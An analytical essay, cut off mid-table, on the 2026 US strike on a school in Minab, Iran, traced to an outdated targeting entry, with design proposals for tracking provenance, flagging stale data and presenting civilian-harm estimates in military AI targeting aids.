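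Most of the dead were children, but the counts differ. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 dead, and WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* gives at least 165. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles struck the site.

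The military's mistake concerned *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from, when someone collected and last checked it, and what people or software have done to it since. The facts that would have spared the school were in satellite images, on the internet and in an American analyst's note, but not in the database entry.

### How a school stayed on a target list

In 2013 the building was still inside the base. Over the next three years, according to Orenstein's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* in Just Security, a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as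 early as 2017.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises what the Los Angeles Times found about that note. It never reached commanders because the analyst had used a digital tool with no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB either. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

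Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026). According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were all in place, so it was probably recent enough to show a school.

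One explanation is that people looked at the image with the label "naval base" already in mind. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that analysts had missed "subtle but important changes" in the satellite images, according to Newser. A football pitch and brightly painted walls don't seem subtle, though they may be to someone checking hundreds of buildings from above.

Before the war, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) turned the old label into coordinates for a strike. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that the underlying information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Orenstein points out that American doctrine requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept an inherited entry. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind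 a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is not publicly known whether CENTCOM used it.

CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), drawing on CNN's earlier report, adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly flagged the need for re-verification. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed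 it.

Erfan reports Bloomberg's finding that Hegseth's orders cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied to TribLive that only one person had remained but gave no other number. A former official told the same outlet that work had stopped on updating the no-strike lists, which name schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. A current list would have given the military a second record of the building, and software can easily detect coordinates that appear on both a target list and a no-strike list.

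### The dispute over AI's part

Investigators considered early on whether software was to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that they had examined AI models, data-crunching programs and other technical means of gathering intelligence. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Press accounts of the internal findings, quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, attributed the strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Semafor's sources also blamed human mistakes throughout the targeting chain.

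Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that three failures had compounded one another: outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian protection, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Staff had used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

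These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Nobody has shown that an AI model selected the school, and the building's military label predates Project Maven. According to Bloomberg's sources, people left a check to software, which may never have been designed to make it, and took the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing was wrong. The software made this human error easier to commit. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that human error is hard to separate from systems that shape how people process intelligence. Orenstein suggests that, if Maven imported old DIA codes without verification, it may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike package by making it look like the product of reliable analysis. This is conjecture, because the public does not know what Maven displayed about the building.

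Palantir's division of labour is reasonable if everyone who uses the software understands it, but some of CENTCOM's staff evidently did not. A line on the screen reading "Maven has not checked the age of this information" would have taken almost no effort to add and would have corrected their misunderstanding.

The two investigations also appear to contradict each other. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's described staff who waited for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the databases and the target-development platform but did not transfer with the target into Maven. In that case, someone earlier in the process would have dismissed a warning, and someone using Maven would have seen the target without it. Only the inquiry's report could settle whether this happened.

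### An unpublished inquiry and several legal opinions

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM kept it. A US official told CNN that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved many layers. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

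CNN's sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Most commanders were therefore not receiving the lesson, which was about information failing to reach commanders. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed DIA review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One official defended this by saying that the independent inquiry replaced that review.

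Lawyers have therefore had to judge the strike largely from press reports and satellite images. Most agree that calling it an accident does not settle whether it was lawful. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the findings reported in the press showed a breach of the law, even if nobody had meant to hit a school. Orenstein finds a probable breach of the duty to verify, separate from any breach of the ban on attacking civilian objects. The target was a fixed building in a place American forces could observe, the data on it were years out of date, and unclassified images showed its new use. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful is enough to comply with the ban on attacking civilian objects, so that question also depends on whether anyone should have checked.

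This conclusion does not depend heavily on the 2019 note, because one recent satellite image would have been enough without it. A commander could plausibly say the note was unavailable because it was in an unconnected tool, though the state had had years to connect its own systems since the similar failure over the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Commentators disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) notes that not every violation is one. Orenstein argues that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and that a targeting error by people who did not know the building was a school falls well short of that standard. Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge, because negligence can be enough. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes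 nearly the opposite view. It argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that this failure was so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. Lawfare also considers a war crime possible if individuals acted recklessly enough. Erfan reports that the UN has said the strike likely meets the legal definition of a war crime. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) revisited the available evidence on whether the strike violated the law at all.

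The Asser Institute's inference seems too strong for what is publicly known. A mistake that would be obvious to someone looking at the building is weak evidence about the state of mind of people who may not have looked. The institute's weaker claim, that they accepted the risk, depends heavily on what the bypassed warnings contained. A commander warned that much of the Iranian target data was old would know that some entries were probably wrong. A warning that this building now had a playground would be much more incriminating.

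Orenstein recounts that after the first explosion the school's principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and began calling parents, and that the second missile hit that room. If all the missiles followed a programme that nobody reassessed, nobody could have cancelled the rest of the attack, whatever the first impact might have revealed.

### How quickly an entry goes out of date

An old entry is not necessarily wrong, since most naval bases are still naval bases ten years later. The risk can be estimated. If an entry was correct at the start and the building has the same chance *r* of changing use in each year, then after *t* years

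probability that the entry is still correct = (1 − r)^t

If a building has a 3 percent chance of changing use each year, a ten-year-old entry is still correct with a probability of 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. On a list of 1,000 such entries, about 263 would describe a building's former use. The 3 percent is invented, and the real figure must differ greatly between a dry dock and an office block.

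| Chance of a change each year | Still correct after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

The formula also works for hours. If a lorry parked in the walled yard has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any given hour, the last row applies with hours in place of years, and a ten-hour-old sighting of the lorry is more likely to be wrong than right.

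The same calculation can give each entry an expiry date. At 3 percent a year, the probability falls below 95 percent after about 20 months and below 90 percent after about three and a half years. A database could calculate these dates for every type of target and flag entries for review before they expire. It would have to set earlier dates before a war, because a rate measured in peacetime is too low when armies leave their known sites and displaced families move into empty buildings.

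A targeting aid must measure the age of its information from the last observation of the target. A reviewer who confirms an entry by rereading it updates the review date but not the information. The Minab entry had been through several reviews. A screen showing a recent "last validated" date would have been accurate, but it would have reassured the commander more than a screen with no date.

A commander who knows that an entry is 74 percent likely to be correct still does not know whether that entry is wrong, so the estimate cannot replace looking at the building. For a fixed site under open skies, a new image will often show within minutes whether the entry is correct. The estimate is most useful for deciding which of several thousand entries to check first.

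### One report that looks like three

Officers often deal with doubtful information by looking for a second source. Whether that helps depends on where the second source got its information.

Suppose that an officer puts the chance that the yard is an armed group's supply depot at 20 percent. Then an informant reports that it is one. Assume that such a report is four times as likely to arrive if the yard is a depot as if it is not. Statisticians call that number the report's likelihood ratio, and use it to update the odds:

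new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a depot |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
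| One report and two copies of it | 0.25 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |

A copy of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1 because, once the original exists, the copy is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. An officer who mistakes two copies for independent reports will believe the claim is nearly certain when the odds are even.

Copies of a report are hard to recognise because each gets its own number, date and letterhead. For example, an informant tells a patrol about a supply depot, and the patrol's brigade shares the report with an allied army. The allied army enters it in its own database, and a week later the entry comes back through an intelligence exchange. Each step is routine and honest, but the copy looks newer than the original because it carries the date it was forwarded. If a language model then writes that "multiple sources indicate a supply depot", the reader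 cannot tell that the reports all came from one informant.

Something similar may have happened at Minab. The DIA's label, CENTCOM's coordinates and each revalidation could have looked like separate confirmations, although they may all have come from information dating to when the building was part of the base. This problem matters more with a platform such as Maven, which merges many data feeds, because feeds that agree may all be repeating what one person or sensor saw.

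Many reports are only partly independent. Two analysts who watch the same drone video will share any mistake that the camera angle causes, though one may notice a detail that the other missed. If each report after the first has a likelihood ratio of 2, given what the earlier ones contained, three of them bring the probability to 80 percent. Nobody can measure these ratios precisely in a war, but software can still group reports by origin and display "three reports, one original observation", which matters more than refining the arithmetic.

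Secrecy makes it harder to group reports by origin. Intelligence services hide their informants' identities even from allies, so two agencies might unknowingly use the same informant under different code names. They could exchange a coded marker that reveals only that two reports have a common origin. If they refuse, the display should show "independence unknown", and the officer should give the second report little weight.

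### What a provenance record must hold

Seven kinds of information would let someone detect the failures described so far. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the Minab entry as press reports describe it.

| Item | What it should record | The Minab entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person or sensor that made the original observation, with a marker that all copies share | The DIA supplied the label; the original observation is not public |
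| Collection date | When someone or something last observed the target itself | Reportedly about seven years before the strike, for the imagery |
| Last check | Who compared the entry with a newer observation, when, and which one | Several revalidations that corrected nothing |
| Inference steps | How someone got from the observation to the label | Apparently from the building's former place inside the base |
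| Conflicting reports | Evidence for a different use, including evidence in other systems | The analyst's 2019 note, in an unconnected tool |
| Human edits | Who changed or confirmed the entry, and on what grounds | Not public |
| Software version | The model and settings behind any label, score or summary | Not public |

The inference steps can show what would make an entry wrong. For example, a building may be listed as military because it stands inside a base's perimeter. That inference fails if a new fence leaves the building outside. If the database stores the reason, software can watch for changes to the perimeter and reopen every entry that depends on it. Without the reason, people using the database won't know that a new fence could change the classification.

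Each edit needs a name and a reason so that colleagues can see why it was made and whom to ask about it. An analyst who replaces "possible school" with "barracks" may have had excellent evidence or may have clicked on the wrong row. Recording the software version helps trace the effects of a fault. If developers discover that one version of an image model mistakes grain silos for missile silos, they need to find every target that version labelled, including those that people have approved but not yet attacked.

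A commander with 43 seconds for each target cannot read seven fields, so the first screen should show only the age of the last observation, the number of independent origins and any unresolved conflict in the information. These take up about as much room as a confidence score. The legal adviser and the analysts should be able to open the remaining fields with one click.

Older entries will lack much of the information needed to complete the record, because details such as the version of an image model that labelled a building were not recorded in the 1980s. Writing "Collection date unknown" is more useful than leaving the field blank, because people tend to read a blank as the absence of a problem. It also lets a legal adviser see that the entry cannot establish what the building is used for now, however official it looks.

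### How summaries lose caveats

Commanders mostly read summaries, and summaries get shorter on the way up. The following invented entry passes through three rounds of shortening.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Analyst's report | Building appeared to belong to the naval base in March 2016. New fence and street gate since then, purpose unclear. Obtain fresh imagery before any strike. |
| Database entry | Building appears to belong to the naval base. New fence and gate. |
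| Target summary | Naval base building, fenced. |
| Commander's list | Naval base building. |

No single step contains an outright lie, but by the last stage nothing in the text prompts the reader to question it. The first shortening removes the date and the request for new imagery, so a statement about 2016 becomes one about today. The second turns "appears to belong" into a plain fact. It also makes the fence, which the analyst had mentioned as a reason for doubt, sound like a security measure.

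Staff officers have long made all these changes, but a language model can make them for a thousand targets in a few minutes, in confident and uniform prose. It can drop a caveat without misunderstanding anything, because an instruction to produce one line per target forces it to leave something out, and "purpose unclear" looks less important than "naval base" to anyone who does not know what the fence means. If each round of shortening keeps a particular caveat 90 percent of the time, the caveat has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of surviving three rounds. Out of 1,000 targets that each began with an important caveat, about 270 would reach the commander without it.

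After the Minab strike, President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* attributes this to intelligence that nobody had verified. The article quotes advice to tell a president "you don't know" because of "how hard it is to go back later to correct the record". Errors in a targeting database are also hard to correct, because once a label has been copied into summaries, slides and strike plans, correcting the original entry does not correct the copies unless each one keeps a live link to it.

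Telling a language model to preserve caveats would help, but the model would still select which ones to include. A safer design keeps the collection date, the count of independent origins and the conflicting reports in separate fields that no summariser can rewrite, and displays them next to the summary, so that shortening the summary does not remove them. In the example, the commander would read "Naval base building" beside "label based on an observation from March 2016", "new fence and gate since then" and "one open request for new imagery".

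### Warnings that people can dismiss

Warnings were reportedly bypassed before the Iran campaign, which suggests that displaying a problem may not be enough. If 900 of 1,000 targets carry the same correct notice that their data are more than five years old, the notice does not help anyone tell the school from the other 899. Heeding it would delay most of the campaign, while an officer who dismisses it, even fifty times, sees no consequence on the screen.

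The designers could make the notice more specific. "New fence, three street entrances and a painted playground since the last review" would be much harder to dismiss than a date, but a person or program would have to examine a new image to write it.

For a fixed target, the software could instead block a proposal from going to approval until someone has attached a recent observation and recorded what the building appears to be used for. An officer with authority could override the block by giving a name and a reason. An override would suit a launcher about to fire, but rarely a building that has been on the list for a decade. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 fixed targets would need about 167 hours of work, or two 12-hour days for seven people, which is little compared with the work of preparing an air campaign.

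Blocks have weaknesses too. The repeated revalidations at Minab suggest that staff under pressure may attach a new image but copy the old description. Hiding the old label until the reviewer has described the building would help. A senior commander could also order the block removed for the whole campaign, and no interface can prevent that if commanders control it. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders decided to ignore the warnings. But an order to remove the block would have an identifiable author and date, whereas a thousand dismissed notices can look like ordinary haste.

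Palantir has since added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence" to find anything that would disqualify a target and to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation. Erfan sees the update as repairing the gap that contributed to the strike. The new functions show that the check was technically possible within months of the strike, so it is hard to call the check infeasible now. The update does not prove that the earlier software was defective, and Palantir could fairly say that it has taken on a task that used to belong to the military.

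How much the new functions can catch depends on the information they can reach. A program that reread only the target database would have found no inconsistency in the Minab entry. It would have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or a public map to detect the school. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to people for review. Human review is important because an enemy could protect a barracks by marking it as a school on a public map. A match should lead someone to look at the building rather than automatically remove the target.

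That work needs trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said he could barely find staff for it as early as 2017. If the new functions raise 200 flags in a night and six people are on duty, most flags will get the same treatment as the old warnings.

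Maven can pose a risk even when it raises no flag. The staff who relied on it in February were apparently wrong about what it could do. Their successors have better reason to expect the same of it, so they will be more inclined to assume that the software has cleared any target it doesn't flag. The screen should therefore list the databases and images the re-review consulted and the date of the newest one. A careful officer who read "No inconsistencies found; newest image 2019" would look for another image.

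## Expected civilian harm and its weighing against military advantage

Even when a recent image is enough to identify a target, an attack on it may be unlawful. Suppose fresh drone video shows that the five lorries in the walled yard are carrying rockets. The yard is then a military objective, but families live in the houses behind it. The commander has to forecast how many of them the strike would kill and judge whether those deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying the rockets.

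### How staff arrive at a number

Militaries call the forecast a collateral damage estimate. The American method, set out in a 2012 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has five levels. Staff start by confirming the target and looking for civilian buildings nearby. They then work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments would reach, and try to shrink that distance by changing the weapon, the fuse or the direction of attack. A strike that raises no concern at one level does not go on to the next. Staff estimate casualties only at the fifth level.

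In simplified form, the calculation at that level is

expected deaths = floor area within reach × people per square metre × share of them who would die

The weapon and how it is delivered determine the area affected. The type of building affects the share of occupants who would die, since a mud-brick house may collapse in a strike that would leave a reinforced concrete building standing. The number of people often comes from a reference table of typical densities for homes, offices and other buildings by day and by night, because drone footage can show people in a courtyard but not indoors.

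For the yard, assume that 300 square metres of housing lie within reach and that half of the people inside would die.

| Assumption | People within reach | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Midday, most residents out | 3 | 1.5 |
| Night, usual number of residents | 12 | 6 |
| Night, every house also shelters displaced relatives | 36 | 18 |
| Night, usual number of residents, but the rockets explode and four times the floor area is within reach | 48 | 24 |

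The first two rows show the method's value. Striking at midday would cut the expected deaths from six to one and a half, and software can compare thousands of such combinations in the time an officer needs for one. The last two rows use the same formula, but their estimates are three and four times as high as the second row's because they use different facts about the houses and the lorries.

### What the estimate leaves out

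The 2012 instruction warns that the method cannot reliably predict secondary explosions of munitions or fuel at the target and does not account for passersby.

Unidentified people may also be miscounted. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. An officer who reads "2 civilians, 7 unidentified" may weigh two civilian deaths, when the estimate should count nine unless evidence removes the doubt.

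An estimate also normally covers only the people near the target and assumes that the target itself is correct. If planners at Minab believed that the school was a naval building, they would have had no reason to count anyone inside it as a civilian. The missing term is easy to write:

additional expected deaths = chance that the target is civilian × deaths inside it if it is

If an old entry lists a building as a barracks, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is now a school where a strike would kill 100 people, that chance adds five expected civilian deaths. Staff who estimate zero because the building's neighbours are far away have left out the largest risk, which is that the building itself is full of civilians.

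The effects on water, power and hospitals are harder to estimate. In *Deciding under algorithms*, an analysis on the ICRC's blog, Geairon argues that the gravest consequences of attacks on civilian infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from the long disruption of connected services, not from the first blast. An electrical substation may power an army radar, a hospital and a district's water pumps. Officers weighing a strike on it used to know only that a blackout might follow. Software like that used by power companies can simulate the grid and estimate how long the outage would last, which districts it would affect and what it would do to the hospital. Geairon concludes that an attacker with such tools can foresee more and must exercise more diligence.

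Wartime data are poor, though. Geairon notes that models often miss improvised repairs, alternative networks and informal aid routes, and that they handle diffuse harm badly, such as the loss of a school that also served as a shelter. A single total would further hide these weaknesses, since someone would have to decide how many days without clean water equal one death. It is better to list these effects on their own line, for example "hospital without mains power for 3 to 9 days; generator fuel for 2".

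### Hawija and the partner's estimate

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State built car bombs. The explosives stored there detonated and devastated the surrounding district. At least 70 civilians died, and an investigation by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners counted at least 85. The Netherlands was flying for a coalition led by the United States, which had supplied the intelligence. The planners expected no civilian deaths. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters could refuse targets on the country's behalf but did not refuse this one.

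A commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. It found that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information and could have known that civilians lived near the factory.

An estimate of zero civilian harm from striking a bomb factory in a town depends on at least two assumptions, that the industrial area is empty at night and that the explosion will not reach any homes. Both were wrong in Hawija, where displaced families had settled in and around the industrial area. A partner who receives only the number cannot see these assumptions, let alone question them. If the estimate includes the note "assumes nobody sleeps in the industrial area", the partner can ask who checked. If it also includes "quantity of explosives unknown", the partner has a reason to wait.

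In the Dutch officers' defence, a small air force cannot duplicate American intelligence, and allies guard their sources. But an ally can list the assumptions behind an estimate without revealing its sources. Within one army, an office can likewise list the assumptions behind a figure its software produces for a commander.

### Why the mean is not enough

Estimates of civilian harm usually reach the commander as one number, often the mean. A commander might have two ways of attacking the same target. Plan A is certain to kill three people who live in the building. In plan B, nobody lives there, but there is a 10 percent chance that thirty people are meeting in the hall next door.

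| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean deaths | 3 | 0.10 × 30 = 3 |
| Chance that no civilian dies | 0% | 90% |
| Worst plausible outcome | 3 deaths | 30 deaths |
| Chance that at least one of 20 such strikes kills thirty people | 0% | 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% |

Reasonable commanders could prefer either plan. B will probably spare everyone, but an army that carries out twenty strikes like it will almost certainly kill thirty people in a single strike. The more important difference is that with plan B, someone can check the hall before the strike. Ten minutes of drone video of its entrance might show whether the true figure is zero or thirty, but a commander who sees only "3" has no reason to ask for it.

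The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it does not say which figure counts as the expected harm. Plan B has a one in ten chance of killing thirty people, so the mean is three deaths and the worst case is thirty. If the phrase covered only harm that is more likely than not, plan B would count as harmless. That reading seems too lenient, because an attacker who knows of the risk can hardly say afterwards that nobody could have expected the deaths.

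A usable display for the yard might therefore read: "Most likely 6 deaths. Range 0 to 18. About 24 if the rockets explode. Assumes the usual number of residents at night. Nobody has observed the houses since Tuesday. Not included: people in the street, damage to the water main." The commander can read this in about fifteen seconds and can act on each sentence after the first.

The range should be well calibrated, and the only way to check this is to compare earlier estimates with the harm those strikes caused. "Worst plausible" also needs a fixed meaning, such as a toll that staff expect one strike in twenty to exceed. Otherwise a cautious analyst will enter a catastrophic toll for every target, and commanders will learn to ignore the figure. The order in which commanders see the information also matters, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see (anchoring). A commander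 who first reads "6" and only later learns about the displaced families may raise the estimate only to 8 or 9 when the evidence supports 18.

### How casualty thresholds become permissions

Many militaries use the estimate to decide who may approve a strike. The American armed forces set a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If staff expected more civilian deaths than that, the decision went to a more senior officer or a politician. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was reportedly about thirty, and in some later operations it was zero. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

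Formally, a threshold for expected civilian deaths only determines who must approve an attack, not whether the harm is lawful. It is sensible to send the hardest decisions to people with more authority, and a threshold of zero means that a senior officer considers every civilian death that staff foresee. With a threshold of fifteen, an officer whose estimate is fourteen needs nobody's permission, and finding a way to reduce the estimate to four changes nothing on the form. After some weeks, the staff who prepare proposals learn what will pass and start to treat any estimate below fifteen as acceptable.

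Israeli officers interviewed for Abraham's investigation of Lavender said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of advantage and harm for every target. If the officers are right, someone had weighed civilian harm against military advantage for a whole class of people before anyone knew what a particular man was doing or who lived in his building. Two hundred strikes, each expected to kill 15 civilians, would add up to 3,000 expected deaths without one decision reaching a senior officer.

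When estimates of deaths contain random errors, a review threshold also tends to let through the strikes whose harm was underestimated. Suppose 300 proposed strikes would each kill 15 people, but random errors put the estimate at 10 for a third of them, 15 for a third and 20 for a third. With a threshold of 12, the 100 strikes estimated at 10 go ahead without further review. They kill 1,500 people, 50% more than the estimated 1,000, even though nobody manipulated the estimates and they are correct on average across all 300 proposals.

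An army that wants to keep thresholds could apply them to the worst plausible outcome instead of the mean, which would send plan B to a senior officer. It could also add a second limit on total harm over a week. Even with both changes, the thresholds would not be a test of proportionality.

### Who states the military advantage, and when

Armies estimate civilian harm far more methodically than they state what they gain from a strike. AP I requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct", and the label "high-value target, priority 2" is neither. A more concrete statement would be: "These lorries supply the rocket battery that has shelled the town since Monday. Without them it will probably fall silent for about two days." A legal adviser can test this statement by asking whether the battery has other stocks, or whether anyone is still in the town. The statement can also go out of date,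 since the battery may have moved by Thursday.

The officer responsible for the operation that the strike serves should write that statement. An analyst can establish what the lorries carry, and software can rank them by type against a thousand other targets, but neither task shows why the commander needs the battery silent this week. The United Kingdom and several other states have declared that military advantage means the advantage anticipated from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. An officer can therefore count a bridge's destruction as part of a wider assault, but "degrades the enemy" is still too general, because it would be equally true of every target in the war.

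An officer who reads "strike recommended, 6 expected deaths" before recording the expected military advantage may overstate that advantage to justify six deaths. When staff choose the target themselves, they can record the advantage before the software estimates anything. They can't do this when the software proposes the target, but the platform can still show the target and the evidence for it first, and withhold the rank, recommendation and harm estimate until the officer has written two sentences on the advantage. If the target is a launcher about to fire, one sentence over the radio is enough. Recording the advantage first gives only partial protection against a wrong recommendation, as the drone experiment showed, but it lets a reviewer see whether the stated advantage grew after the estimate appeared.

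The military advantage is also a forecast, so staff should discount it for the chance that the strike fails. In the earlier example of strikes on suspected militants at home, a real militant was in the house in 77 of 100 strikes. If every strike kills five relatives or neighbours, including the 23 that bring no military gain, the army kills 500 bystanders for 77 successes, or about 6.5 per success rather than five.

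### Should software say that harm is excessive?

If an aid estimates the harm and an officer states the advantage, the remaining step looks small. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write it as a formula. An attack is lawful in this respect if

IH ÷ MA ≤ p

where IH is the incidental harm, MA the military advantage and p the highest ratio that is not yet excessive. They describe a hypothetical system and leave open whether anyone could build all its parts. Their aim is to show that, as a matter of programming, legal tests can form part of a targeting system. In their design, learned components handle the complexity of the battlefield while explicit rules keep the reasoning open to inspection.

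Using a program to apply a written p has clear advantages. The program applies the same p on the first day of a war and on the day after an ambush, when officers may be angry and exhausted. A parliament, a court or an ally can also read and dispute a written p, whereas a commander's sense of proportion goes unrecorded unless somebody asks about it.

The first problem with the formula is that it moves the legal judgment into the officer's rating of military advantage and the value of p, which somebody may have set years earlier in an office far from the war. Suppose that p is 1 and that officers rate military advantage from 1 to 10. For the yard at night, with six expected deaths, a rating of 5 gives a ratio of 1.2, which makes the strike unlawful. Raising the rating to 7 lowers the ratio to 0.86 and makes the strike lawful, although the rockets and the houses are the same. The formula also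 treats plans A and B alike if IH is a mean.

A developer might try to avoid choosing p by training a model on past decisions to predict which attacks earlier commanders approved. If those commanders accepted too much harm, the model's predictions will repeat their error. The model also cannot detect what is new about the attack being assessed. Lawyers who oppose machine verdicts object more fundamentally that lives and military gains have no common unit, so better measurement cannot determine whether harm is "excessive". The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude after considering the whole situation, including things nobody has turned into data, and it must be applied by a person who can give reasons and answer for them.

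They add that only someone who understands death can weigh a life. This seems the weakest legal argument, because courts examine what a commander knew and decided, not what the commander felt, and people who fully understood death have approved terrible attacks. The objection about reasons is stronger. An officer who approves a strike because the screen reads "proportionate" cannot explain to a court why the harm was acceptable, just as the officer with an unexplained score of 87 could not explain why the yard was a target.

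The cockpit and command-post experiments found that wrong recommendations damage users' decisions more than wrong information about the situation does. The label "proportionate" is a recommendation, and it answers the one question on which later observation cannot expose an error. Observers can establish after a strike that a building was a school, but they cannot prove that six deaths were too many.

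An aid that could flag problems with an attack but never clear one would avoid much of this. For example, it could show that the same headquarters recently refused a strike that promised more advantage for less harm. The commander would then have to explain the difference or reconsider. The weakness of this design is that staff may take the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong, as reportedly happened at Minab. The screen should therefore read "proportionality not assessed" when the aid raises no flag.

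### Is the standard itself changing?

Some lawyers think it is too late to argue about machine verdicts because the software is already reshaping the law. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that the law of targeting leaves commanders a wide margin of judgment, while programmers need exact parameters. An army that introduces AI therefore has to turn qualitative judgments into quantitative ones, and Vestner argues that this is likely to make the law's open terms, including proportionality, more objective.

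Geairon makes a narrower claim, that the legal standards stay the same while the range of harm a commander can foresee grows. The cases on the reasonable commander fit this claim well. Vestner's prediction may still come true in practice. If every large army set p near the same value, a judge asking what reasonable commanders do would find that value hard to ignore. But an internal software setting is poor evidence of what states accept as law, particularly if they keep it secret. A state that wants a more precise standard can propose one openly, and shouldn't acquire one because a contractor needed a number to finish the product.

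### How far experts disagree

Both sides of this dispute make assumptions about how well people judge proportionality, and one experiment has tested this directly. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, report on 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read about two planned attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base, and were told there was no less harmful way to gain the advantage. Those who considered the target legitimate gave the largest number of civilian deaths they would permit. They could also answer that no deaths were acceptable, that almost any number was, or that they could not say.

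The table shows the answers of those who named a number.

| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
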